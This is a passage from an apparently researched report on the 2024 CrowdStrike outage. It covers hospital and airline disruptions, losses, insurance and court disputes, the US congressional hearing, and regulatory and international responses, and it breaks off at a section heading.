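The outage also affected emergency services in several countries. Tully and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the London Ambulance Service received 4,500 emergency calls that day, but the temperature reached 31°C, so heat may have caused some of the demand. Their own data show that some American hospitals lost access to the systems in which they read ambulance crews' notes, so a patient could arrive before staff were able to read them.

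### Inside one hospital system

ECU Health runs nine hospitals in eastern North Carolina. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports 8,647 crashes there on 19 July, affecting about 60% of its 14,500 devices. The electronic health record, which holds patients' notes and test results, kept running throughout, but staff could not open it from a crashed workstation.

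The update reached ECU Health at 12:09 a.m. local time, when few people were using the system. About a third of the servers that deliver the health record to staff crashed, but many others escaped because they were not in use. Many of the mobile phones that ECU Health had given clinical staff a few months earlier also still worked, and staff could use them to give patients medication when nearby workstations were down.

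Most of ECU Health's workstations recovered after a restart, once the corrected file was available. Technicians had to repair 729 devices by hand, about 8% of the 8,647 that crashed. Most devices were working again within 24 hours, which would have been much harder if technicians had needed to visit every one that crashed.

Staff at ECU Health reported the first crashes at 1:30 in the morning, but nobody told the executive on call until 3:40. Dennis and colleagues call this a missed opportunity, but otherwise judge that the hospitals carried on with minimal disruption. They work for ECU Health, so this is the organisation's assessment of itself. They list medication errors and delayed test results among the risks of such an outage, but do not count how often either happened.

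### What scans of 2,232 hospitals found

Tully and colleagues give a broader picture, covering 2,232 hospitals that all used health record software from the company Epic. They already had a system for detecting ransomware attacks on American hospitals, which regularly contacts the hospitals' internet-connected computers and records whether they respond. This let them compare 19 July with the two weeks before and after it.

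Two kinds of scan found disruptions at 759 hospitals, or 34.0%. One checked each hospital's internet addresses every three hours and flagged a disruption if the number of answers differed from the two-week baseline by at least two standard deviations, more than it would usually vary. Every two and a half hours, the other checked the interface through which outside programs request patient records. The address scans alone identified 460 of the hospitals, the interface scans alone identified 206, and both identified the other 93.

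The interface scans recorded an average of 6 hospital computer failures a day before the outage, 128 on 19 July and an average of 10.5 a day afterwards. The faulty update therefore probably caused most of the failures on 19 July, although the scans could not confirm the cause at each hospital.

The researchers then tried to identify what each of 1,098 disrupted services did, by visiting its web page or examining its code.

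| Type of service | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing | 239 | 21.8% | Patient records, medical scans, fetal monitoring |
| Operational | 169 | 15.4% | Staff schedules, bill payments, printers |
| Research | 58 | 5.3% | Clinical trial databases |
| Not relevant or unknown | 631 | 57.5% | Donation pages, software still in testing |

More than half of the services had no known connection with patient care. These include services that the researchers could not identify because of a hospital's security settings, and some of those may have mattered to patients.

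Most disruptions were short. According to the study, 58.1% ended within six hours and 7.8% lasted more than 48 hours. The study describes the first figure as a share of services, but both figures match the counts of hospitals. Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans flagged, 321 recovered within six hours and 43 took more than two days.

The scans show which computers stopped responding, but not what happened to patients. Some hospitals may have worked around the failure, while others may have had serious problems that the scans missed. A health record can stay online after the workstations used to open it have crashed, as happened at ECU Health. The scans were also less able to detect services hosted in the cloud or behind firewalls. Every hospital in the sample used Epic, so the 34.0% may not apply to American hospitals in general.

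Neither Tully and colleagues nor Dennis and colleagues attribute any death to the outage, but neither group measured deaths, so their work doesn't show whether anyone died because of it. To find out, researchers would have to compare patients treated during the outage with similar patients treated on ordinary days. Tully and colleagues point out that little data of this kind exists on any failure of hospital computers.

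### Why Delta took longer than United

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). United cancelled far fewer, and its systems were fully back online by the morning of 22 July, according to the airline's own account in a lawsuit described in Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

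| | United | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Flights cancelled | More than 1,600 | About 7,000 |
| Passengers affected | More than 200,000 | More than 1 million |
| Loss, by the airline's own account | $113.7 million | More than $500 million |
| Loss per cancelled flight | About $71,000 | About $71,000 |

The last row is a rough calculation, and the two airlines may not count the same costs. But it suggests that Delta lost more mainly because it cancelled more flights, not because each cancellation cost more.

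Delta had particular trouble with its crew-tracking system. An airline that does not know where its crews are cannot easily assign them to flights, even if the planes are ready, and each cancellation leaves more crew members in the wrong city. Ed Bastian, Delta's chief executive, said staff had to restart 40,000 servers by hand and that Delta depended "by far" more on CrowdStrike and Microsoft than its competitors did. CrowdStrike disputed this.

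The US Department of Transportation investigated why Delta recovered more slowly than other airlines (Associated Press, 2024). The department has since closed the investigation, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

The reason for Delta's delay affects who should pay. If Delta had many more affected machines, the faulty update caused most of the delay. If its crew system was unusually fragile, CrowdStrike can argue that Delta caused part of its own loss.

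### Countries that escaped

Russia and China reported no impact from the outage, according to Computer Weekly's opinion article *One year on from the CrowdStrike outage*. Both countries have limited their reliance on Western technology. There was probably some impact, since both economies are large and some foreign companies there use the same software as their head offices. But a small impact would make sense if few organisations there used Falcon.

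This kind of independence protects a country only from failures of foreign products. If most Chinese organisations used one Chinese security product, a faulty update to it could cause great damage in China and very little elsewhere.

### What it cost

The best-known estimate of the losses, $5.4 billion, comes from the insurance company Parametrix and covers only the Fortune 500. About a quarter of those companies were affected, which puts the average loss at about $43 million each. Losses varied widely, since Delta's claim alone equals more than 9% of the total.

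The estimate covers only the largest American companies, so it leaves out smaller businesses, public bodies and organisations based in other countries. It also excludes passengers' and patients' own losses, such as a missed holiday or a postponed operation. The ratings agency Fitch projected a financial impact of up to $10 billion, according to Computer Weekly.

Both figures are estimates, not totals of actual bills, and such estimates can differ widely. After a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026, the analytics company CyberCube thought insured losses would most likely be below $100 million, while the insurance broker Acrisure estimated $700 million, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026).

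### What insurance covered

Business insurance against computer failures often does not pay for accidents. According to Claims Journal, some policies cover only malicious attacks. Others cover an accidental failure at an outside supplier, but commonly only after a waiting period of eight to 12 hours. Most of the hospitals that Tully and colleagues found with address scans recovered within six hours. If their other systems recovered as quickly, those hospitals could not have claimed for lost business under a policy with that waiting period.

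United Airlines says that its insurance policies cover a loss of $113.7 million, but it had to bear the first $50 million itself. Its insurers would therefore pay at most $63.7 million, or 56% of the total.

Several insurers shared this risk in layers, each paying only for losses beyond what the layers below it cover. Homesite Insurance held half of a $10 million layer that starts once the insurers' part of the loss passes $45 million. United says seven other insurers paid and only Homesite refused, according to Insurance Business.

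The dispute is largely about $20.4 million that United spent on stranded passengers, including meals, hotels and travel credits. If that spending counts toward the loss, the loss would fill Homesite's layer and Homesite would owe its full $5 million. Otherwise, the insurers' part of the loss would be about $43.2 million, which would not reach the layer.

United argues that its policies cover these payments because the law required them. It says the Department of Transportation told it to care for its passengers and warned of penalties of $75,000 per violation. Homesite replies that United has not identified any law that required the payments, and that United itself called the travel credits "gestures of goodwill". Romero reports that Homesite also believes United has already recovered some of its losses from third parties and is trying to collect twice. On 20 July 2026, Homesite asked a federal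 court in Illinois to rule on the dispute, and United sued Homesite the next day.

CrowdStrike is not a party to United's suit. If United wins, its passengers' costs will have passed to the airline and then partly to its insurers, but not to CrowdStrike.

### Contracts that limit what the vendor owes

CrowdStrike's terms of service make it hard for customers to recover large losses. According to Computer Weekly, customers under these terms should not use the software where a failure could endanger life, safety or the environment, or cause significant financial losses. Airlines and hospitals still used it, though perhaps not always on the machines the term is meant to exclude.

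Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who also runs a security company, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind. A customer could therefore win in court and still receive very little.

Without these caps, one bad update could bankrupt a vendor, and vendors would probably charge much more to cover the risk. The estimated $5.4 billion in losses for the Fortune 500 alone is almost as much as CrowdStrike's customers were paying it per year for subscriptions in July 2026. But the caps also give vendors less financial reason to prevent damage, because they pay for only a small part of it.

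### Delta against CrowdStrike

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. It alleged that CrowdStrike "cut corners, took shortcuts" and avoided the testing it advertised, as quoted in ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. Its claims included breach of contract, fraud, computer trespass and gross negligence, which means carelessness much worse than an ordinary mistake.

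On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed Delta's claims of intentional misrepresentation and fraud against CrowdStrike, but allowed the airline to try to prove gross negligence. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, but Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reported that the judge had dismissed the bulk of it.

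The gross negligence claim may matter more than the number of claims that survived, because courts are often less willing to enforce a liability cap when a company has been grossly negligent. Kolochenko had thought that even ordinary negligence would be hard to prove, but he added that evidence at trial could change this. Delta can argue that CrowdStrike released an untested rule to everyone at once, while CrowdStrike can cite its years of successful updates.

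CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, said he was confident that the contract would limit any remaining claims to "single-digit-millions of dollars". That would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) stated that the case was still in discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence before a trial.

### Passengers and shareholders

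Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike in federal court in Texas in August 2024, accusing it of negligence and public nuisance. They hoped to represent everyone in the country whose flight the outage had delayed or cancelled. One of them, Julio del Rio, wanted the company to pay for new flights and Uber rides.

The court dismissed the passengers' case in June 2025 without deciding whether CrowdStrike had been negligent. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the court relied on the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that blocks state-law claims related to airline services. Congress wanted to prevent each state from making its own rules for airlines. The court applied the law to a software company because the harm the passengers described was the loss of an airline service.

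On appeal, three Fifth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of the passengers' suit on 20 May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026). In June, Chiem (2026) reported in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* that the passengers had asked the full court to rehear the case. They want CrowdStrike held liable for the stress and physical injuries they say they suffered while stranded.

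CrowdStrike's shareholders, led by New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, also sued. They said the company had kept its share price artificially high by concealing its inadequate testing, according to Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026). Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case on 12 January 2026 without ruling that the testing was adequate. Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reported that he found the shareholders had not given enough reason to believe that executives had a motive to mislead investors or had been severely reckless.

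The shareholders chose not to file a revised complaint, which ended the case, according to the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check. Other shareholders had brought seven suits against CrowdStrike's directors and officers on the company's behalf. Courts in Texas and Delaware dismissed all seven in March and April 2026.

### What CrowdStrike paid

CrowdStrike has offered settlements to some customers. It described the total as "immaterial" and said its insurance would cover all of it. It also gave customers what it called commitment packages. Some customers and others still have claims against the company, which says it cannot yet estimate what these might cost.

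CrowdStrike's other costs from the outage, such as legal fees and extra testing, came to $75.4 million after insurance in the six months to July 2025, or about 3% of its revenue. In the quarter to July 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) recorded a net recovery of $14.5 million on these costs. It also called the quarter the best in its history, with annual subscription revenue up 25% from a year earlier.

Computer Weekly reported that CrowdStrike's shares fell by 36% within two weeks of the outage, but a year later were 65% higher than on the day it happened. The fall may have worried executives, but it did not compensate people whose flights or operations were cancelled.

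### Whether any government claimed compensation

Malaysia's government asked CrowdStrike and Microsoft to consider compensating those who had lost money. This was the closest any government came to making a legal claim against the United States, where both companies are based.

CrowdStrike's 2026 filing lists no lawsuit by a government over the outage. It does mention inquiries by public authorities, and the customers with claims against the company could include public bodies. DiNapoli holds public office, but he sued because New York had invested in CrowdStrike's shares, not to recover the state's losses from the outage.

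The outage crossed borders within minutes, but the disputes over who pays for it have been between private parties, under their contracts and national law. The main lawsuits are all in American courts and mostly involve American companies and passengers. An airport in Zurich or Singapore that lost money would have to rely on its own contracts and insurance. A passenger stranded there could ask the airline for help under whatever rules applied to the flight, but had no contract with CrowdStrike.

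## How national legislatures and regulators responded

The courts left most of the losses with customers, insurers and the public. Legislatures and regulators could have investigated the outage independently of CrowdStrike and changed the rules for companies like it, which a lawsuit over money could not do, but they did little of either. Most told the organisations that use such software to prepare better for the next failure.

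### One witness in Washington

On 22 July 2024, three days after the outage, two Republican chairmen, Mark Green of the House Committee on Homeland Security and Andrew Garbarino of its cybersecurity subcommittee, asked CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, to testify in public. They gave the company two days to schedule a hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Green, Garbarino Request Public Testimony From CrowdStrike CEO*, 2024). CrowdStrike replied that Adam Meyers was the appropriate witness, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2024).

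Meyers leads the team that tracks hacking groups, so his expertise was in the threats Falcon detects, not in how CrowdStrike releases files. Green said he had hoped to hear from Kurtz directly. Mark Montgomery, who runs a cybersecurity policy group, disagreed. He told Axios that Congress needed someone who could explain the failure, whether or not that was the chief executive (*CrowdStrike heads to Capitol Hill in first hearing on global outage*, 2024).

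The hearing on 24 September lasted 95 minutes, and Meyers was the only witness. Green first asked whether an AI or a person had decided to launch the update. Meyers answered that AI had made no decision in that process, which he described as standard, but he did not say who had approved the file. Green later asked CrowdStrike in writing to specify how much it relied on AI or automation to update its products. The company replied only, "The July 19 incident was not caused by AI." The committee therefore never learned how much of the release process ran without human approval.

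Green then asked whether updates went out worldwide all at once. Meyers said that CrowdStrike had sent them to all customers "in one session" and had since changed this. Green called that his biggest concern and gave up the rest of his time. Laurel Lee, a congresswoman from Florida, asked Meyers to agree that the lack of a phased release had been catastrophic. He replied only that the company now released updates in phases.

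Lee also asked whether security software could realistically work outside the kernel. Meyers said that working in the kernel was the most effective way with the current design of Windows. When Lee replied that it was not the only way, Meyers called it "the industry standard". Garbarino later told him that competitors thought CrowdStrike's kernel access and frequent updates went against industry standards, and Meyers said he was not aware of any standards that governed the matter. The two answers are compatible if he meant common practice the first time and written rules the second. If no written rules existed, customers and regulators had no agreed standard against which to judge CrowdStrike before the outage.

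The hearing barely touched on the government's dependence on a few vendors. In a written statement, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, called for federal purchasing policy to avoid adding to that dependence, but nobody at the hearing asked Meyers about it. Mike Ezell came closest when he asked what the committee should do about single points of failure. Meyers called it a tough question and did not propose a specific measure. A letter published by Senator Schatz's office warned the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, about relying on too few contractors, especially for software with kernel access.

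William Timmons, a congressman from South Carolina, asked how CrowdStrike would compensate the people who had missed flights or lost business. He argued that the prospect of paying damages was the main reason a vendor would avoid repeating such a failure. In reply, Meyers talked about getting customers back online. Timmons may have overestimated this deterrent, because most security vendors' contracts cap their liability.

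### A rehearsal for an attack

Green quoted Jen Easterly, the head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), who had called the outage "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do to us". He said he wanted to make sure such an attack never happened. Garbarino asked members to imagine what a skilled foreign government could do if a routine update could cause this much disruption. The chairmen's letter of 22 July had already warned that hackers backed by China and Russia were watching the American response, though it acknowledged that the outage was not an attack.

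The comparison has some merit, since an attacker who gained control of a vendor's update channel could crash the same machines on purpose. But it also makes companies like CrowdStrike look like the solution. If the main danger is China, the government needs a close partnership with them, which Meyers repeatedly offered, whereas if it is a careless release, the government may need to regulate them. Members spent much of the hearing on foreign hackers, the coming election and attacks using AI, subjects on which Meyers was an expert and CrowdStrike was an ally of the government.

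Carlos Gimenez, a congressman from Florida, worried that AI would eventually generate millions of attacks a day, and wondered whether critical systems would have to become less connected. Meyers did not expect that, and predicted that organisations would run their own AI systems and that "it won't be a handful of AIs that are being used across the globe". A fault in any one system would then have stayed fairly local. Two years later, however, many businesses and public services relied on models from a few companies.

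The hearing produced a public, sworn account of how CrowdStrike released updates before and after the outage, along with the company's written answers. The House Committee on Homeland Security's published record of it contains no findings or recommendations for legislation. Two members mentioned bills of their own, but neither bill would have affected how vendors release updates. Green's was meant to address the shortage of cybersecurity workers, and Tony Gonzales wanted a reserve of specialists who could help in emergencies.

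Axios reported that lawmakers had no other hearing on the outage scheduled at the time, and that the chance of further hearings or legislation would depend on whether members were satisfied with Meyers's answers. Several seemed to be, including Green, who praised his humility, and Gonzales, who called him a brave man.

Senator Chuck Grassley demanded an explanation from Kurtz in a letter of 1 August (Grassley 2024). Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, said he would introduce a bill to make airlines, which were among CrowdStrike's customers, more resilient (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Larsen Statement on Flight Cancellations and Delta Investigation*, 2024).

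### The review board that might have investigated

The United States had a body that seemed well suited to a public investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden had ordered its creation in 2021, and it was loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Its members came from government and industry. In April 2024 the board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" in a report on how Chinese spies had got into American officials' email.

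Perez reported in MeriTalk that CrowdStrike looked like a leading candidate for the Cyber Safety Review Board's next review. Congressman Ritchie Torres was among those calling for one. ACM USTPC, the US policy committee of a large computing society, urged the government to give the board the resources for a review and wanted investigators to ask where gaps in international coordination had caused problems. At the hearing, Eric Swalwell asked Meyers whether the board should review the outage and whether CrowdStrike would cooperate. Meyers promised full cooperation but did not say whether there should be a review.

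Rob Silvers, the board's chairman, would not say either. He said at an event in Washington that the board considered how severe an incident was, whether a deep study would produce new lessons, whether others had already studied it closely, and whether a review was in the national interest. The outage was clearly severe enough. CrowdStrike's own detailed analysis may have counted against a review, although an independent board could have checked the parts that outsiders cannot. The board could not compel evidence. According to Federal News Network, the Department of Homeland Security had asked Congress to give the board limited subpoena power and to let members start a review themselves by a two-thirds vote.

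The board went on to investigate Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers backed by the Chinese state, but its members were dismissed before they could finish. On 20 January 2025, the first day of the new Trump administration, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the order also covered the department's AI Safety and Security Board.

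The board never published a review of the CrowdStrike outage, which might have answered Lorin Hochstein's questions about the company's earlier practices.

Senator Mark Warner and others later urged the Department of Homeland Security to re-establish the Cyber Safety Review Board (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*). In November 2026, 28 months after the outage, members of both parties proposed a bill to create a review board for cyber incidents and AI. DiMolfetta linked the proposal to a series of technology outages (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

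### The auditors and the transport department

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a short paper on the outage the day before the hearing. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) restates GAO's earlier advice to agencies on managing suppliers, testing software, planning for failures and sharing information. GAO did not investigate CrowdStrike. The paper also reports that agencies had not yet carried out 528, or about a third, of the 1,624 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010.

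The paper emphasises that agencies should test new software, including critical security patches, before using it. This is sensible in general, but it could not have helped with the July file because customers had no way to delay it. CISA, the agency responsible for helping others with such incidents, was itself affected.

In the main American investigation of a company's conduct during the outage, the Department of Transportation examined Delta rather than CrowdStrike. Pete Buttigieg, then the transportation secretary, wanted to make sure that the airline was following the law and looking after its passengers. Reuters reported that the department closed the case in November 2025 without seeking a penalty and announced this in June 2026. In a statement quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026), the department found that passengers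 had received prompt refunds and adequate help. It told Delta to inform customers promptly of their right to a refund.

It is hard to tell how much the closure reflects Delta's conduct. In 2024 the department said it had received many complaints about the airline. Its closing statement also cited President Trump's instruction that enforcement should serve the public interest, and under Trump the department had been reversing penalties against airlines. In December 2025, for example, it waived $11 million of a settlement with Southwest Airlines over an earlier breakdown. The statement did not explain why Delta took so much longer to recover than its competitors, which would have been the most important finding for its lawsuit against CrowdStrike.

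CrowdStrike received inquiries about the outage from government agencies. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some agencies were also asking how the company recorded revenue from certain customers. Those questions have more to do with investors than with the safety of updates.

### Britain: lessons for banks

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms in Britain, spoke to firms during and after the outage. It found that consumers suffered minimal harm and that no part of the financial industry was affected more than the others. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* attributes this partly to preparation, because firms that had already listed their most important services and the systems each one needed knew what to repair first. Some affected firms provided services to other regulated firms, which spread the disruption.

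The FCA was assessing its own rules and did not publish a comparison of prepared and unprepared firms, so it is hard to say how much the rules helped. They gave firms until March 2025 to show they could keep important services going in "severe but plausible" scenarios, and the FCA now cites the outage as an example of such a scenario.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) addressed all its recommendations to financial firms. It said they should test updates before installing them, consider releasing them to one group of users at a time, and ensure that contracts require suppliers to report incidents. Some firms were considering using computers with different operating systems so that one fault could not stop them all. The FCA described the suppliers as "unregulated third parties", and it had no general power to tell CrowdStrike how to release updates.

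### Germany: talks with the vendors

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) dealt more directly with the vendors. Critical infrastructure operators in several sectors had notified the BSI of disruption, as German law requires (BSI, 2024). According to heise online's *Global IT outage*, the BSI discussed CrowdStrike's analysis reports with the company before publication and also wanted Microsoft to act.

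The BSI then set deadlines of 15 August 2024 for analysing the effects in Germany and continuing to track the recovery, and 30 September for evaluating CrowdStrike's final report (BSI). This was closer to supervising the vendor than anything American regulators or the FCA did. But the tasks mostly involved gathering information, and the BSI pursued them through talks rather than binding orders to CrowdStrike.

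There was little objective data on the losses, so the BSI and Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, also invited affected companies to fill in an online survey. The 331 responses are not representative of German business, since only affected organisations took part. Techzine reported that 62% had crashes on their own computers, while 48% were affected through suppliers, customers or partners. These figures add up to 110%, so at least a tenth of the organisations were affected in both ways.

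According to Bitkom (2024), the outage hit on average 32% of PCs and laptops and 51% of servers at the 205 companies that had crashes of their own. Of these companies, 64% could not open some applications, 58% could not reach some data, and 7% lost data. About 23% had solved their problems within six hours, but 52% needed more than a day and 8% more than five days.

These recoveries look much slower than those in the American hospital study, in which most disruptions ended within six hours, but the two studies measured different things. The hospital scans recorded when a service started responding again, while the German companies reported how long they had problems, which could include clearing a backlog or repairing the last laptops. A regulator that checked only whether servers were online could conclude that a crisis was over while many businesses were still dealing with it.

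### Australia and India: coordination on the day

The machines crashed on Friday afternoon in Australia, and the federal government convened its National Coordination Mechanism, which brings together ministers, agencies, states and affected industries during an emergency. The Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency, warned the public about malicious websites and unofficial code advertised as fixes for the crashed computers. These measures helped people cope with the outage but did not require CrowdStrike to change anything.

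The Reserve Bank of India reported the same day that only ten banks and other lenders had disruptions, all minor. It explained that few Indian banks used CrowdStrike and that most kept their critical systems out of the cloud. It then advised the institutions it supervises to stay alert and keep their services running. India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, passed on CrowdStrike's instructions for the manual repair.

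### Laws that reach the suppliers

When the outage happened, Europe and Britain had passed or were well advanced in preparing laws that apply to technology suppliers as well as their customers.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the most developed of the relevant laws. The EU adopted it in December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their systems, report serious incidents and include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical, inspect it and recommend changes. The supplier can refuse a recommendation if it explains why, but national regulators can then require financial firms to stop using the service as a last resort.

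The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 names, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not CrowdStrike, OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks often reach AI models through one of those three clouds, so supervisors can examine part of what a hosted model depends on. This does not give them the same access to an independent company that trains the model and decides when to replace it.

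NIS2, an EU directive broader than DORA, covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law. It defines an incident by its effect on data or services, so an accidental crash counts as well as an attack. It also applies to companies that manage security for others. CrowdStrike sells such a service alongside its software, so NIS2 probably covers at least that part of its business. These companies must manage risks to the systems they use to serve customers and limit the effect of incidents on those customers. A regulator could argue that this duty includes releasing updates carefully, but the directive does not specifically require staged rollouts. NIS2 has no separate category for AI developers, although some hosted models may count as cloud services.

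Britain's regime for critical third parties comes closest to regulating the mistake that CrowdStrike made. Parliament created it in 2023, and the regulators proposed detailed rules that December, seven months before the outage. The final rules took effect on 1 January 2025 and apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. Among other things, these suppliers must assess and test changes to their important services before making them. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and that month the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers.

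The British government announced a cyber security and resilience bill in the King's Speech on 17 July 2024, two days before the outage, so the outage did not prompt it. The version ministers introduced in November 2025 extends existing duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and it lets regulators designate critical suppliers. CrowdStrike could be covered because of its managed services or through designation. An AI company could also be designated, but the bill does not cover companies simply because they provide AI models.

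| Law | Position on 19 July 2024 | Changed because of the outage? | CrowdStrike | AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Adopted, not yet applied | No | Not on the first list of critical suppliers | Large clouds that offer AI models are listed; OpenAI and Anthropic are not |
| NIS2 (EU) | Adopted, national laws due in October | No | Probably covered for managed security services | No separate category; some may count as cloud services |
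| Critical third parties regime (UK) | Act passed, detailed rules in draft | Main design already in the draft | Not designated as of January 2026 | None designated as of January 2026 |
| Cyber security and resilience bill (UK) | Announced two days earlier | Not the reason for the bill | Possible, for managed services or by designation | Possible, by designation |

### Why the vendor kept control of its releases

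Most authorities dealt with the organizations they already oversaw. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, the US Department of Transportation regulates airlines, and the US Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies. None of them was responsible for security software, so each told the software's users to prepare for its failure. The US House committee could question CrowdStrike, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) could negotiate with it, but the committee could not order the company to change its release process without new legislation.

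Regulators have good reasons to concentrate on users. A bank that can still pay its customers while its computers are down is protected against faulty updates, cyberattacks and floods. Regulators also know much more about how banks work than about how to write detection rules, and a badly designed regulation on releasing updates could leave users exposed to attackers for longer.

But users can do only what the vendor allows. The FCA's advice to phase updates across groups of users became practical for Falcon's content updates only after CrowdStrike added the necessary settings in August 2024. CrowdStrike had more than 20,000 customers in critical infrastructure and government, according to the disclosure form that Meyers gave Congress. To prevent this kind of failure, it is far more efficient for CrowdStrike to send its files to a few machines first than for each of those customers to buy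 spare equipment and rehearse for a crash. CrowdStrike made that change within two weeks, before the hearing and without an order from any of these authorities. Unless a contract or a law requires the staged rollout, CrowdStrike can abandon it.

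## Why no international rules followed

No state appears to have proposed an international agreement in response to the outage, though one could have required vendors in every participating country to stage their rollouts. International bodies published several relevant texts, but none binds states, and work on two had begun before July 2024.

### What international bodies did

The text that most directly addresses CrowdStrike's mistake is CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide for software manufacturers that the agency wrote with the FBI and Australia's cyber intelligence agency. When the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) announced the guide, it said the outage "highlights the global ramifications when system updates go wrong". The guide encourages manufacturers to make safe deployment part of software development, whether for phones, laptops or cloud services. It is not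 legally binding, and only two countries' agencies wrote it. It also appeared almost three months after CrowdStrike had started to release its content updates in stages.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and reports to the G20, a group of large economies. In a letter of 18 October 2024, *To G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, FSB chair Klaas Knot cited the outage as an example of how an incident outside the financial system can disrupt it. To help authorities respond to such incidents, he offered a common form for reporting them, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE).

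A bank that operates in several countries may have to report the same failure to each country's regulator in a different form. The FSB's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) provides a shared list of 99 pieces of information, such as the incident's cause and effects, and covers accidents as well as attacks. But 51 of the 99 are optional, and the format does not define which incidents a bank must report or how quickly. National authorities can decide how much of it to adopt, "if at all" (FSB, 2024). The FSB had been working on the format since at least April 2023, and the outage gave it a new argument for the project. It published the final version in April 2025 (FSB, 2025). FIRE could help regulators compare reports after a failure like CrowdStrike's, but it would not have stopped the faulty file.

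The Basel Committee, which sets global standards for bank regulation, had also started before the outage. It published draft principles on banks' dependence on outside suppliers on 9 July 2024, ten days before the crash (Basel Committee, 2024). It issued the final principles in December 2025 and noted that its decisions "have no legal force" (Basel Committee, 2025). They can still influence national rules because the committee's members commit themselves to its work.

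In September 2025 the Cyber Expert Group of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery*. The document advises financial authorities, banks and their suppliers on how to handle a major incident together. Its recommendations include agreeing in advance who will coordinate the response and holding regular exercises. It warns that a crisis that starts at a supplier may spread faster than others. It describes its contents as "non-binding, high-level principles" and does not mention CrowdStrike.

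A binding rule was perhaps more likely in aviation, because the outage had disrupted thousands of flights and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, can adopt standards that its member states must either follow or formally depart from. ICAO's existing security standard on computer systems covers protection from "unlawful interference", which does not describe a supplier's mistake. Before ICAO's 2025 Assembly, its Council proposed updating a resolution on cybersecurity to emphasise resilience to "cyber threats and risks". That wording is broad enough to include accidents, but an Assembly resolution does not bind states as a standard does.

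Any UN member state could have raised the outage in the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which discussed the security of information technology from 2021 to 2025. Its first formal session after the outage opened on 2 December 2024. The summary in Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2024) lists threats such as ransomware, attacks that use AI and cryptocurrency theft, but not the CrowdStrike failure.

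The same is true of the group's work as a whole. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) traces its debates on threats over four years. Almost all the incidents the paper names were deliberate, including ransomware attacks on governments and the explosions of communication devices in Lebanon in September 2024. Germany, where the outage had disrupted several critical sectors, told the group about attacks that had interrupted health care, child benefits and pension services for 1.7 million people. Some delegates may have mentioned CrowdStrike, but it did not shape the discussion.

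The July 2025 final report of the UN Open-Ended Working Group on ICT security reaffirmed 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms of responsible State behaviour". A permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, has since replaced the group. At the Mechanism's first substantive session in July 2026, the campaign group Access Now urged it to address security risks from AI, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026).

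### Why existing law did not reach the outage

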